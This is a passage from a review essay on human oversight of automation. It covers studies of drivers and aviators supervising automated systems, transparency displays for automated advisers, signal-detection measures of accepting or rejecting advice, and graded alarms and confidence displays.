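Manzey and colleagues also discuss studies with conflicting results. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid at all, and their performance fell further if the aid recommended an action as well as naming the problem. They tended to follow the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Lorenz and colleagues, however, found that people coped better after their aid failed completely if it had been carrying out the actions itself. Those people had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses,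 but this may be because it gave them a fixed interval in which to veto its plan, which changed the time pressure they were under.

### The dispute over realistic settings

In laboratory experiments, a higher degree of automation has generally improved routine performance but worsened both awareness and performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this trade-off among professional operators in full-scale nuclear plant simulators and did not find it. In related work, they searched for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop. They have argued that the field should consider no longer basing designs on levels of automation.

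David Kaber has defended levels of automation, while accepting that they rest on assumptions that need more testing. He and Endsley had found that intermediate levels improved performance both in normal operation and when the automation failed, and he would rather improve the models' predictions than abandon the models.

Both sets of results could be right. A student who learned a task that morning knows little about it beyond what the session provides, so taking away the work removes most of the student's chance to learn. Licensed operators have years of experience and work in crews. The automation in the Halden start-up experiment also stopped and waited for help when it met a problem. Only a few crews can take part in such simulator studies, so a moderate loss could go undetected.

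The operators' experience may matter most in the long run. If professional crews show no trade-off because they still have skills from manual work, as Bainbridge's argument would suggest, the trade-off might appear in later operators who have only supervised the automation. The simulator experiments cannot rule this out because they tested people who already knew how to run a plant.

### What drivers look at when the car drives

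Partly automated cars are a test of what people do with good information when they no longer have to act on it. These cars steer and control their speed, but the driver must watch the whole time and be ready to take over. The driver can see the road just as well as in manual driving.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and half in simulators. It measured differences between manual and automated driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the automation on, drivers shifted their gaze away from what mattered for driving (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). They looked less at the road and mirrors (0.62) and more at the instrument panel (0.66) and other things off the road (0.40).

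Overall, workload did not change (difference 0.04, confidence interval -0.08 to 0.15). Overload therefore does not explain why drivers looked away, and on average they did not find supervising restful either. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers get bored and look for something to do, which brings their workload back up to a comfortable level.

Evidence on phones and other side tasks is weaker. In simulators, drivers did side tasks much more with the automation on (0.76), but that figure comes from only three samples. On real roads, the increase was small and not statistically significant (0.11, *p* = 0.24), though an experimenter was usually in the car, which may have kept people off their phones. Familiarity with the automation could increase side tasks. In one of the on-road studies, Naujoks and colleagues found no overall difference, but drivers who already knew such systems did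 more side tasks when the automation was on.

The shift in gaze is the best supported of these results. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it, though they did find signs of bias in the results on workload and side tasks. They count the instrument panel as irrelevant to driving, but a driver who supervises an automated system has good reason to check a panel that shows whether the system is on. Some of the extra glances may therefore be part of the supervision the driver is supposed to be doing, although that can't explain the extra glances at other things off the road.

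Endsley and Kiris's participants still knew the facts but no longer understood what they meant, whereas these drivers took in fewer facts to begin with. The driving studies did not measure what the drivers understood, so they provide little evidence about passive processing. They do show that feedback as rich as a view of the road does not hold people's attention once a machine is steering.

It may also matter who decides when the automation takes over. In another of the on-road studies, Cooper and colleagues saw more signs of fatigue when drivers were told to use the automation than when they could choose whether to use it.

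### Twenty-four Army aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Army experiment that varied both the display and the operator's control over the automation. The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. Each did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: turning off warning lights within five seconds, answering radio calls to their own callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel to keep two tanks near a set level.

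An automated helper could take over any of the four tasks. It performed about as well as a novice or slightly better, with a target score of 85 per cent on tracking and 80 per cent on the other tasks. It decided when to help using a model that estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks on the screen. With voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest handing over a task and green to suggest taking it back, but the aviator chose whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the system switched tasks back and forth itself. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act, and aviators could use the panel to adjust how the system made decisions. The opaque display had only the switches.

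Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations, in varying order. The experimenters froze the simulation at intervals to ask about awareness. These are the average scores. The best possible score for each of the three kinds of awareness is 1.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
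| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Choosing the handoffs affected comprehension more than the transparent panel did. Averaged over the two displays, it raised the score from about 0.64 to 0.84 (partial η² = 0.63, a measure of how much of the relevant variation in scores the factor accounts for). The panel lowered comprehension overall from about 0.78 to 0.70 (partial η² = 0.35). The drop was 0.13 when handoffs were forced but only 0.03 when they were voluntary. Aviators who chose their handoffs did somewhat worse on perception, possibly because deciding about handoffs took their eyes off the tasks.

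Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency also raised workload (*p* = 0.002, η² = 0.35) and harmed multitasking and the monitoring of the warning lights, but their table of averages shows the reverse. They flipped the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. With the original signs restored, the aviators multitasked better with the panel and did slightly better on the lights. Their own workload ratings hardly differed. The overall workload result comes from a statistical combination of ten measures. A higher value on such a combination doesn't inherently mean more workload, which may be how the conclusion was reversed. Unless the signs in the table are wrong, the experiment does not show that transparency made the work harder.

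In the summary, projection is also better with opaque displays, but the averages are far higher with the transparent panel (partial η² = 0.62). Vogl and colleagues advise the Army to use opaque displays by default and show the reasoning only on request. That advice therefore rests mainly on the modest loss of comprehension.

That loss of understanding could have come from crowding. The transparent display gave aviators more information, but it also added a panel to scan and extra controls to think about. A fair test of transparency would need a third display, either with an equally large panel of useless information or with the reasons fitted onto the existing switches. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the panel's content or its mere presence reduced the aviators' understanding.

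The evidence that voluntary handoffs help is also weakened by how the study measured comprehension and projection. One sample question for comprehension asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Aviators who had made the handoffs themselves would naturally remember. The participation account predicts this in a sense, but knowing who did which task is a limited kind of understanding. The sample question for projection asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which is not much like the foresight a pilot needs in an emergency.

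The aviators also spent little time just watching, since they left tasks to the automation only 6 to 15 per cent of the time on average. Even when handoffs were forced, they did most of the work themselves, but they no longer had a say in when the automation took over.

### Results that separate the accounts

If feedback is what matters, a good enough display should let people who only watch perform as well as people who take part. The first two Halden transparency experiments give this some support, since added information helped operators catch more deviations without changing the machine's share of the work. But no group ran the equipment by hand, so the experiments do not show how much the displays narrowed the gap between people who watch and people who take part.

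If understanding depends on taking part, people should understand less when they lose control but the display stays the same. That happened in the 1995 navigation experiment and also under the Army's forced handoffs, subject to the reservations about the questions. The participation account is harder to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's finding that people were more aware when the computer did the selecting, and with the extra checking that Lorenz and colleagues saw under the highest degree of automation.

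Those exceptions make more sense if work uses up attention as well as directing it. People stay engaged with the part of the task they do and may have less attention left for the rest. This would also explain why Manzey and colleagues' students could make repairs by hand and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Designers would then have to let operators keep practicing whatever they will need to do in a failure, so someone who may have to diagnose faults should still diagnose some of them. AI researchers have tried something similar with cognitive forcing, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the system's.

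None of these experiments gave a good display both to people who watched the automation and to people who did the task by hand, and then made the automation fail. The Army study came closest, but its aviators were busy with the tasks nearly all the time, and its extra panel mostly explained the helper's decisions about workload instead of showing the state of the tanks or the radio. It is still unclear how far a display can make up for hours of having nothing to do.

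## Showing an automated adviser's goals, reasons and forecasts

An automated adviser recommends a diagnosis, a route or a vehicle, and the operator decides whether to accept it. Unlike an autopilot, an adviser involves the operator in every decision. But people can still approve whatever it recommends, as some of the students tested by Manzey and colleagues did with wrong diagnoses. One proposed remedy is to show operators the goals, reasons and forecasts behind each recommendation, so that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

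### Three levels of information

The best-known plan for such displays is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in a report of the same name for the US Army Research Laboratory. An "agent" here is a robot or program that plans or acts with some independence. Level 1 information covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is.

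The display levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Endsley's levels build on one another, because an operator must perceive something before comprehending it. The display levels, however, are kinds of information that a designer can combine as needed. According to Chen and colleagues, an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons.

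In one of their examples, an agent proposes sending an unmanned vehicle to a target although another vehicle is closer. On a plain map this looks like a mistake. A level 2 display, which shows the agent's reasons, could use larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner and fainter icons for vehicles whose equipment is less suited to the job. The operator would see at a glance that the closest vehicle lacks the right equipment.

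Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, though a display that does some of the operator's calculations could offset part of the increase. They did not expect trust to rise, because a good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less.

### One mission on one screen

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested such displays with a task in which a student sends one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. The vehicles differ in how long they take, how easily others can discover them and how much fuel they use, and lower is better on all three. Percentages on the screen show how much each factor matters to the mission. Symbols on a map mark rain and other conditions, which matter only if they are on a vehicle's path. An adviser called the Recommender labels the vehicle it recommends Plan A and the other Plan B.

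In an invented mission, time counts for 80 per cent. A drone would need 12 minutes and a ground vehicle 15, and they are otherwise equal. But rain on the drone's path adds 5 minutes, bringing its time to 17, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. The Recommender does not account for the rain, so it recommends the drone.

With level 1 information, the student sees the recommendation and a table in which the row for time is the largest. Nothing looks wrong, because the Recommender has the right goal and the mistake is in its calculation. Level 2 adds which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, and symbols for the conditions it included. The drone is marked as faster, with no rain symbol above its bar in the graph. Level 3 adds the projected results. The drone's bar is labelled 12 and has a green border, and the ground vehicle's is labelled 15.

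The student can now find the mistake, but only by seeing on the map that there is rain on the drone's path and noticing that the graph leaves it out. If the student reads only the graph, the display can make the mistake more convincing, because 12 is less than 15 and that appears to support choosing the drone.

Other mistakes are harder to find. If the Recommender includes the rain but adds 2 minutes instead of 5, the symbol appears where it should and only the number is wrong. The experimenters also put mistakes into a tenth of the correct recommendations, but these were too small to change which vehicle was best. A student who spots a mistake must therefore work out whether it changes which vehicle is best before rejecting the advice.

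### Hits, correct rejections, sensitivity and bias

To find out whether a display exposes mistakes or only persuades, researchers count right and wrong advice separately:

- hit rate *H* = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations
- correct rejection rate *R* = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

If a share *p* of the recommendations is right, the operator's overall accuracy is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*R*.

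Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well an operator oversees an automated adviser. Suppose the adviser makes 100 recommendations and 75 are right. An operator who accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and rejects 50 per cent of the wrong ones decides correctly in 72.5 cases on average (60 + 12.5), fewer than the 75 they would get by accepting everything without looking. If a new display leads the operator to accept 90 per cent of the right recommendations but still reject only 50 per cent of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 80 per cent (67.5 + 12.5), even though the operator is no better at catching wrong advice.

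Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that affect these rates. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Bias (*c*) is how ready the person is to agree, whatever the advice. The formulas are

- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(1 − *R*)
- *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(1 − *R*)]

where 1 − *R* is the share of wrong advice accepted, and *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. Higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a more negative *c* means more readiness to agree.

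Higher sensitivity does not guarantee that people catch more errors. In the example, *d′* rises from 0.84 to 1.28 and *c* goes from −0.42 to −0.64. The operator has become better at telling right advice from wrong but also readier to agree, and so rejects wrong advice no more often than before. With the new sensitivity and the old bias, the operator would have accepted about 86 per cent of the right advice and rejected about 59 per cent of the wrong.

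The vehicle task makes overruling the adviser easier than it often is in practice. With only two vehicles, a student who rejects a wrong Plan A automatically picks the right one. Chen and colleagues also list a case that this task excludes, in which an operator rightly rejects the advice but then makes a different mistake.

### An experiment with 131 students

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each did 100 missions with level 1 information and 100 with all three levels, in varying order. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time, and students were told in training that it was "only reasonably reliable". These are the average results.

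| | Level 1 only | All three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference except the one in correct rejections was statistically significant. Contrary to what Chen and colleagues had expected, the extra information made the work slightly easier, probably because the graph saved operators some arithmetic.

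The rates in the table mean that, over 100 missions, students with the simpler display rejected about 10.5 right recommendations and accepted 7 wrong ones. With the full display, they rejected 6.75 right recommendations and accepted 6.75 wrong ones. Total errors fell by 23 per cent, nearly all because students rejected fewer right recommendations. If accepting a wrong recommendation did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the harm would have fallen by only 8 per cent.

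The Recommender may not have helped the students much. In practice missions without advice, the same students had chosen the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was about the same with the Recommender and level 1 information, and about 87 per cent with the full display. The practice missions came first, so with more experience the students might have done better than 83 per cent without advice.

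The Recommender also showed 67 of the students whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned, correctly, that these labels meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right. The labels changed none of the outcomes overall, though students did use them. When the Recommender was highly confident, students accepted more of the right advice (91 per cent against 87) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64 against 74). The labels changed how readily students agreed, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong, did not differ reliably.

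Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found no sign that the two kinds of information worked together. They had thought a "somewhat confident" label might prompt students to study the graph more closely. The full display also did not reliably protect students from the Recommender's confident mistakes, but there were only five of these in every 100 missions, too few to measure a small effect well.

### More agreement with the adviser

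Other experiments with vehicle tasks have found much the same pattern. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found that a more transparent display raised hits from 88 to 94 per cent but had no overall effect on correct rejections. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, however, greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell right advice from wrong, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft.

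People may agree too readily because they don't study the extra information. If so, letting them ask for it might help, since someone who chooses to see a graph presumably intends to use it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. Students could choose the full display for each mission without penalty, but did so in only 41 per cent of missions, and 33 of the 161 never did. In the first experiment they chose it more often for missions they rated as difficult, but not reliably more often when more of their bonus was at stake. Students were no more accurate when they had the choice than when the display was fixed.

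The fixed displays in the first experiment were also a clearer case of persuasion than the 2024 study. Going from the simpler display to the full one raised the hit rate from 88 to 92 per cent and moved the bias from −0.30 to −0.48. Neither sensitivity nor the correct rejection rate changed reliably, though the latter was highest with the simpler display.

This may be partly because the experimenters mixed the two displays at random, which gave students little chance to settle into a way of reading the full one. But when the second experiment gave each display its own block of missions, the full display still didn't make students more accurate overall. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their studies that used this task, they found that greater transparency improved accuracy, with quicker decisions, lower workload and more trust. The benefit seems real but small enough that a single experiment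 may not detect it.

### Navigators and simulated ships

The vehicle experiments used students and a simple, static task. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments from a wider range of settings, including the nuclear control rooms described earlier. They found that people who responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it tended to have better situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when they were shown information about the agent. The results varied with the task, the agent and how well designers had fitted this information into the main display.

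Van de Merwe then tested the idea with professionals, in research collected in the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. A navigator supervises an automated system that steers a ship clear of others. To decide what the display should show, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and developed the designs in workshops with five. In a later experiment with 34 navigators, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

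Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count this among the favourable results with experts, but they also cite it when they advise care with transparency where decisions are urgent. It is hard to compare with their own experiment because a navigator who supervises a system has no recommendation to accept or reject, and because better awareness does not by itself show that people catch more of the system's mistakes.

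In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg had students steer a ship to avoid another, with an aid that recommended turning left or right. The task had a clear right and wrong answer. The students had learned rules that normally called for turning right and passing behind the other ship, but turning left was sometimes safer. In an earlier version of the experiment, students followed correct advice to turn left only 48 per cent of the time.

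For a new group of 72 students, the experimenters built the collision rules into the aid's calculation and told the students so before they started. These students followed correct advice to turn left more often, 61 per cent of the time, and accepted less of the wrong advice, 68 per cent instead of 85. This is a rare case in which people appeared to respond better to both correct and wrong advice, and the information took up no space on the screen.

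The comparison is weak, however, because the two groups took part in separate studies, the aid had changed, and it gave each new student only four wrong recommendations. The students also still found it hard to tell good advice from bad, since they accepted 72 per cent of the correct recommendations to turn and 68 per cent of the wrong ones.

In a second experiment, half of 56 students saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. They accepted 76 per cent of its right advice and 61 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 75 and 51 per cent for the other students. Neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence figures may have been too similar to be useful, as they ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the aid's actual accuracy ranged from about 59 per cent in the hardest cases to 100 per cent in the easiest.

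### Two meta-analyses that disagree

The large gains in accuracy mentioned earlier come from *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), another meta-analysis, from a doctorate at the University of Toronto, concluded that there was little evidence for transparency as a general principle.

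The two analyses selected studies differently. Sargent and colleagues drew on 81 studies. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, these studies covered several kinds of transparency, such as displays of the raw data behind the advice, ratings of the adviser's confidence and instructions about how its algorithm works. Rajabiyazdi included only randomised experiments that disclosed defined information about the automation. Of the 46 that qualified, 30 measured task performance.

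Rajabiyazdi then asked whether even these experiments were comparable, and grouped them by how much information they added. In the simplest comparison, one group sees the same display as the other, plus one further type of information. Matching experiments in this way left ten in the analysis of performance. From these ten, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that transparency improves performance on average in similar studies.

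That is weaker than finding that transparency has no effect. Ten experiments with varied results are consistent with a wide range of average effects, including beneficial ones. The two analyses also measured somewhat different things, so both could be right. The average over 81 studies measures whether giving people more information of various kinds has tended to help, while the ten matched experiments test whether adding a particular amount to an existing display does. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias or the quality of the studies, and some studies had reported too little data to include.

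Accuracy also has a weakness as the outcome of a meta-analysis, because the same effect on people can change it by different amounts depending on how often the adviser is right. Suppose a display makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. Hits might rise from 80 to 90 per cent while correct rejections fall from 50 to 40. Accuracy then changes by 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 10(2*p* − 1), percentage points, where *p* is the proportion of advice that is right. It rises by 8 points if the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, by 5 points if it is right 75 per cent of the time, and not at all if it is right half the time.

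Merely persuading people to follow the adviser therefore looks beneficial whenever the adviser is usually right, as it was in the vehicle and ship experiments. Sargent and colleagues found that people depended more on the automation, which could account for part of the gain in accuracy, so we can't tell from that gain how many more mistakes people caught.

In Rajabiyazdi's experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with help from a machine-learning adviser. The display showed the adviser's reasons as a graph of how much each measurement had counted, a set of decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that giving reasons improved reliance, trust, performance or workload, but with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

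### Whether the levels mean the same thing in each study

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on the model and found that they had not all built the three levels in the same way. Experimenters put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within one display, and designs differed even between researchers at the laboratory that had developed the model. Results for "level 2" in two studies may therefore not be comparable. The reviewers also wanted more experiments with a control group that saw no transparency information, and they considered it "premature" to treat the model as validated.

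Some of the confusion comes from the original report. In their list of what designers might show, Chen and colleagues put the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They also put uncertainty at level 3, with forecasts, but later experimenters added uncertainty as a separate step.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies, which produced contradictory results on showing people how uncertain an agent is. In one, people trusted the agent more only when they also saw its uncertainty. In another, seeing the agent's reasons raised trust, but adding its uncertainty did not. Showing uncertainty made one system seem easier to use and another harder. The only study to measure situation awareness found that showing reasons and forecasts together improved it, but not when the display also included uncertainty.

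The model's developers were more positive about their evidence. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, wrote that performance had "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. This is hard to reconcile with Bhaskara's review from the same year, which agrees that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance but describes two studies by members of the developers' group in which adding further information made it worse.

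A better defence of the model is that different tasks call for different displays. Tatasciore and colleagues use the model as a guide and adapt it to the task with advice from Australian defence scientists. It may work well as a designer's checklist of goals, reasons and forecasts. But if the display is adapted to each task, its success is little evidence for the levels themselves. The 2024 experiment added levels 2 and 3 together, so it cannot show whether the reasons or the forecasts helped.

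### What makes people catch wrong advice

Reasons and forecasts can expose a mistake only if the operator has something independent to compare them with. In the vehicle task, this is the map. If a faulty weather sensor had kept the rain off the map as well, the graph and the map would have agreed, and the full display would only have made the wrong advice more convincing. An operator who sees only the adviser's own data cannot make the kind of independent check that a ship's navigator can make by looking out of the window.

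The operator also needs a reason to compare. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, people with the more transparent display rejected more wrong advice when the adviser was less reliable. They also kept accepting its correct advice, while people with the less transparent display rejected more of the correct advice. Transparency may therefore be most useful with a mediocre adviser, because people expect to find mistakes. The evidence on wrong advice is tentative, because it comes from a planned comparison and the wider test of whether reliability changed the effect of transparency was not significant (*p* = 0.12).

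Higher stakes might have the same effect. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar task in which people checked the advice more and rejected more of the wrong advice when a cash bonus made mistakes costly. Their own experiment also used a cash bonus but found no such effect. The harm from a real mistake might motivate people more than a bonus does, but experiments that rely on bonuses cannot test that.

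Checking also takes time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle decision. People with less time were less accurate, and greater transparency helped somewhat but did not make up for the difference. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people looked for threatening ships on a moving, radar-like display. An automated aid that directed their attention helped, but making the aid transparent did not improve performance further.

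The recommendation itself may be part of the problem, because people who have seen "Plan A" recommended may read the graph as support for it. *Deciphering automation transparency* raises the possibility of giving people the extra information without a recommendation, so that they reach their own decision. They would then have no answer to agree with, but they would also lose the help of a good recommendation.

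A less drastic change would be to make omissions easier to see. In the rain example, the student has to notice that a symbol is missing. The display could instead list every condition shown on the map and tick those the Recommender had included, leaving a blank beside the rain. The blanks would show the student which conditions to check on the map. The student would still have to check them, because many blanks would be harmless, as some conditions lie off the vehicles' paths.

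## Warnings and confidence displays

A system can also warn operators directly, so they don't have to spot a mistake on a display themselves. An alarm signals a failure, and a confidence display shows how likely the system is to be right in the current case. Norman complained that cockpit alarms were numerous and often unreliable. Better sensors would solve only part of this problem, because when faults are rare, most alarms are false even in a good system.

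### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks a pump 100,000 times, and the pump is faulty in one check out of every 1,000. The monitor detects 99 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. It therefore detects 99 of the 100 faults, but it also sounds 4,995 times when the pump is fine. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2 per cent. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence changes a probability, gives the same answer:

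P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

The answer depends heavily on how common faults are. If the pump were faulty in half the checks, 95 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

Designers could raise the alarm threshold, but if the monitor's readings follow bell curves, a threshold high enough to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would also cut the detection rate to about 81 per cent. Nearly half the alarms would then be real, but the monitor would miss about 19 of the 100 faults instead of one. Designers often prefer false alarms to missed faults. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

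When fewer than half of the alarms are real, people tend to respond slowly or not at all, according to research summarised in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014). Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. Ignoring alarms is not always a mistake, though. An operator who responds to every alarm from the pump monitor makes about 50 needless checks for each fault found, which is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 50 times as bad as making a needless check.

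### Graded alarms

In 1988 Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which have more than one level of warning. A yellow light might mean that a fault is possible, and a red light that it is probable. The operator can then respond to every red light and spend less effort on yellow ones, although the monitor detects faults no better than before. A false yellow light may also do less damage to trust, because it signals only a possible fault.

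Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with a likelihood alarm responded to more true alarms and fewer false ones, particularly when their workload was high. Wiczorek and Manzey found a similar pattern in a simple simulation of a chemical plant's control room. With an ordinary alarm that was right 43 per cent of the time, people responded to about 70 per cent of alarms. With a graded version, 88 per cent of the red alarms and 29 per cent of the yellow warnings were real. People responded to 99 per cent of all red alarms and 31 per cent of all yellow warnings.

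Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then compared three systems with 44 master's students. The students did subtraction problems to order chemicals while the alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container, using only the light. The experimenters had told them how often each colour was right. All three systems gave 68 alerts.

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were real | Alerts responded to |
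|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels of alert | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels of alert | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with three. But the gain came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not fall reliably. The table suggests why, assuming students couldn't tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour. Their 38 responses to the ordinary alarm would then have repaired about 16 faulty containers and 22 good ones. With two levels, they would have repaired about 18 faulty and 10 good.

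The students lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, so they had little reason to respond to yellow lights. In a real plant, a missed fault may be far worse. The advantage of the third level is also uncertain, because students treated yellow almost like green and responded to most amber and red alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well.

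The value of a graded alarm also depends on whether operators can check it. Wiczorek and Manzey let some participants look at raw data before deciding. These participants made far fewer errors, and the type of alarm no longer affected their accuracy, although those with the graded alarm got more of their other work done.

### Pilots, ice and a changing confidence level

A confidence display applies the same idea to advice. In Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing experiment, pilots did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) thought this was partly because operators usually know only how reliable an aid is overall, which doesn't tell them whether to follow its advice in a particular case.

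In one study, 30 instructor pilots used a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a display of its confidence that changed as conditions did. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

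The display was unusually informative. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Many pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy on average but meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right.

Rejecting every low-confidence recommendation can do harm when most of them are right. Suppose an aid that chooses between two options gives 40 low-confidence recommendations, and the operator rejects them all. If 10 are right, the operator avoids 30 errors and makes 10 new ones. If 24 are right, the operator avoids 16 errors and makes 24 new ones, so under-reliance replaces over-reliance and total errors rise. The second case matches the lower confidence label in the 2024 vehicle experiment, where the labels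 brought no overall gain.

A low-confidence signal is more useful if it prompts the operator to look for other evidence before choosing. Checking takes time, which may help explain why results differ between experiments. According to the 2024 study, graded alarms had helped people who were busy with a second task. They may have relied on the labels because they had less time to check anything else.

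### Combining the aid's judgement with one's own

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested whether people can weigh an aid's confidence against what they see. Participants decided whether each image had more blue or orange dots. The task was hard because the split was only about 52 to 48. An aid that was right 93 per cent of the time gave its answer first.

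In one experiment, with 40 people, the aid gave a colour and a rating of how strong its evidence was, for example "Orange 2.14". In another, with 37 people, it gave only the colour. The aid raised sensitivity (*d′*) by 0.48 with the ratings and by 0.55 without them. The difference of 0.07 in favour of the colour alone had a 95 per cent interval from −0.27 to 0.41, so there was no sign that the ratings helped. In a further experiment with ratings and a points score, the gain was 0.58.

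The ratings could have helped participants a great deal. Given how Bartlett and McCarley programmed the aid, the odds that it was right were *e*³ˣ to 1, where *x* was the rating. A rating of 0.2 meant a 65 per cent chance of being right, and 2.14 meant 99.8 per cent. Without the aid, participants were right about 84 per cent of the time, so they should usually have trusted their own judgement when the rating was 0.2 and the aid when it was 2.14. With the aid, they were right about 90 per cent of the time, but they would have reached 93 per cent by always following it.

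Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found similar performance whether the aid's ratings appeared as likelihood ratios, as confidence ratings, in words, or in words with a visual scale. Trouble interpreting the numbers therefore may not explain the results of the experiment above, although its participants had been told only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the container task, people had only the colour of the light to go on, and they used it sensibly. People seem to find it much harder to combine an aid's confidence with their own judgement.

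### A car with a heartbeat

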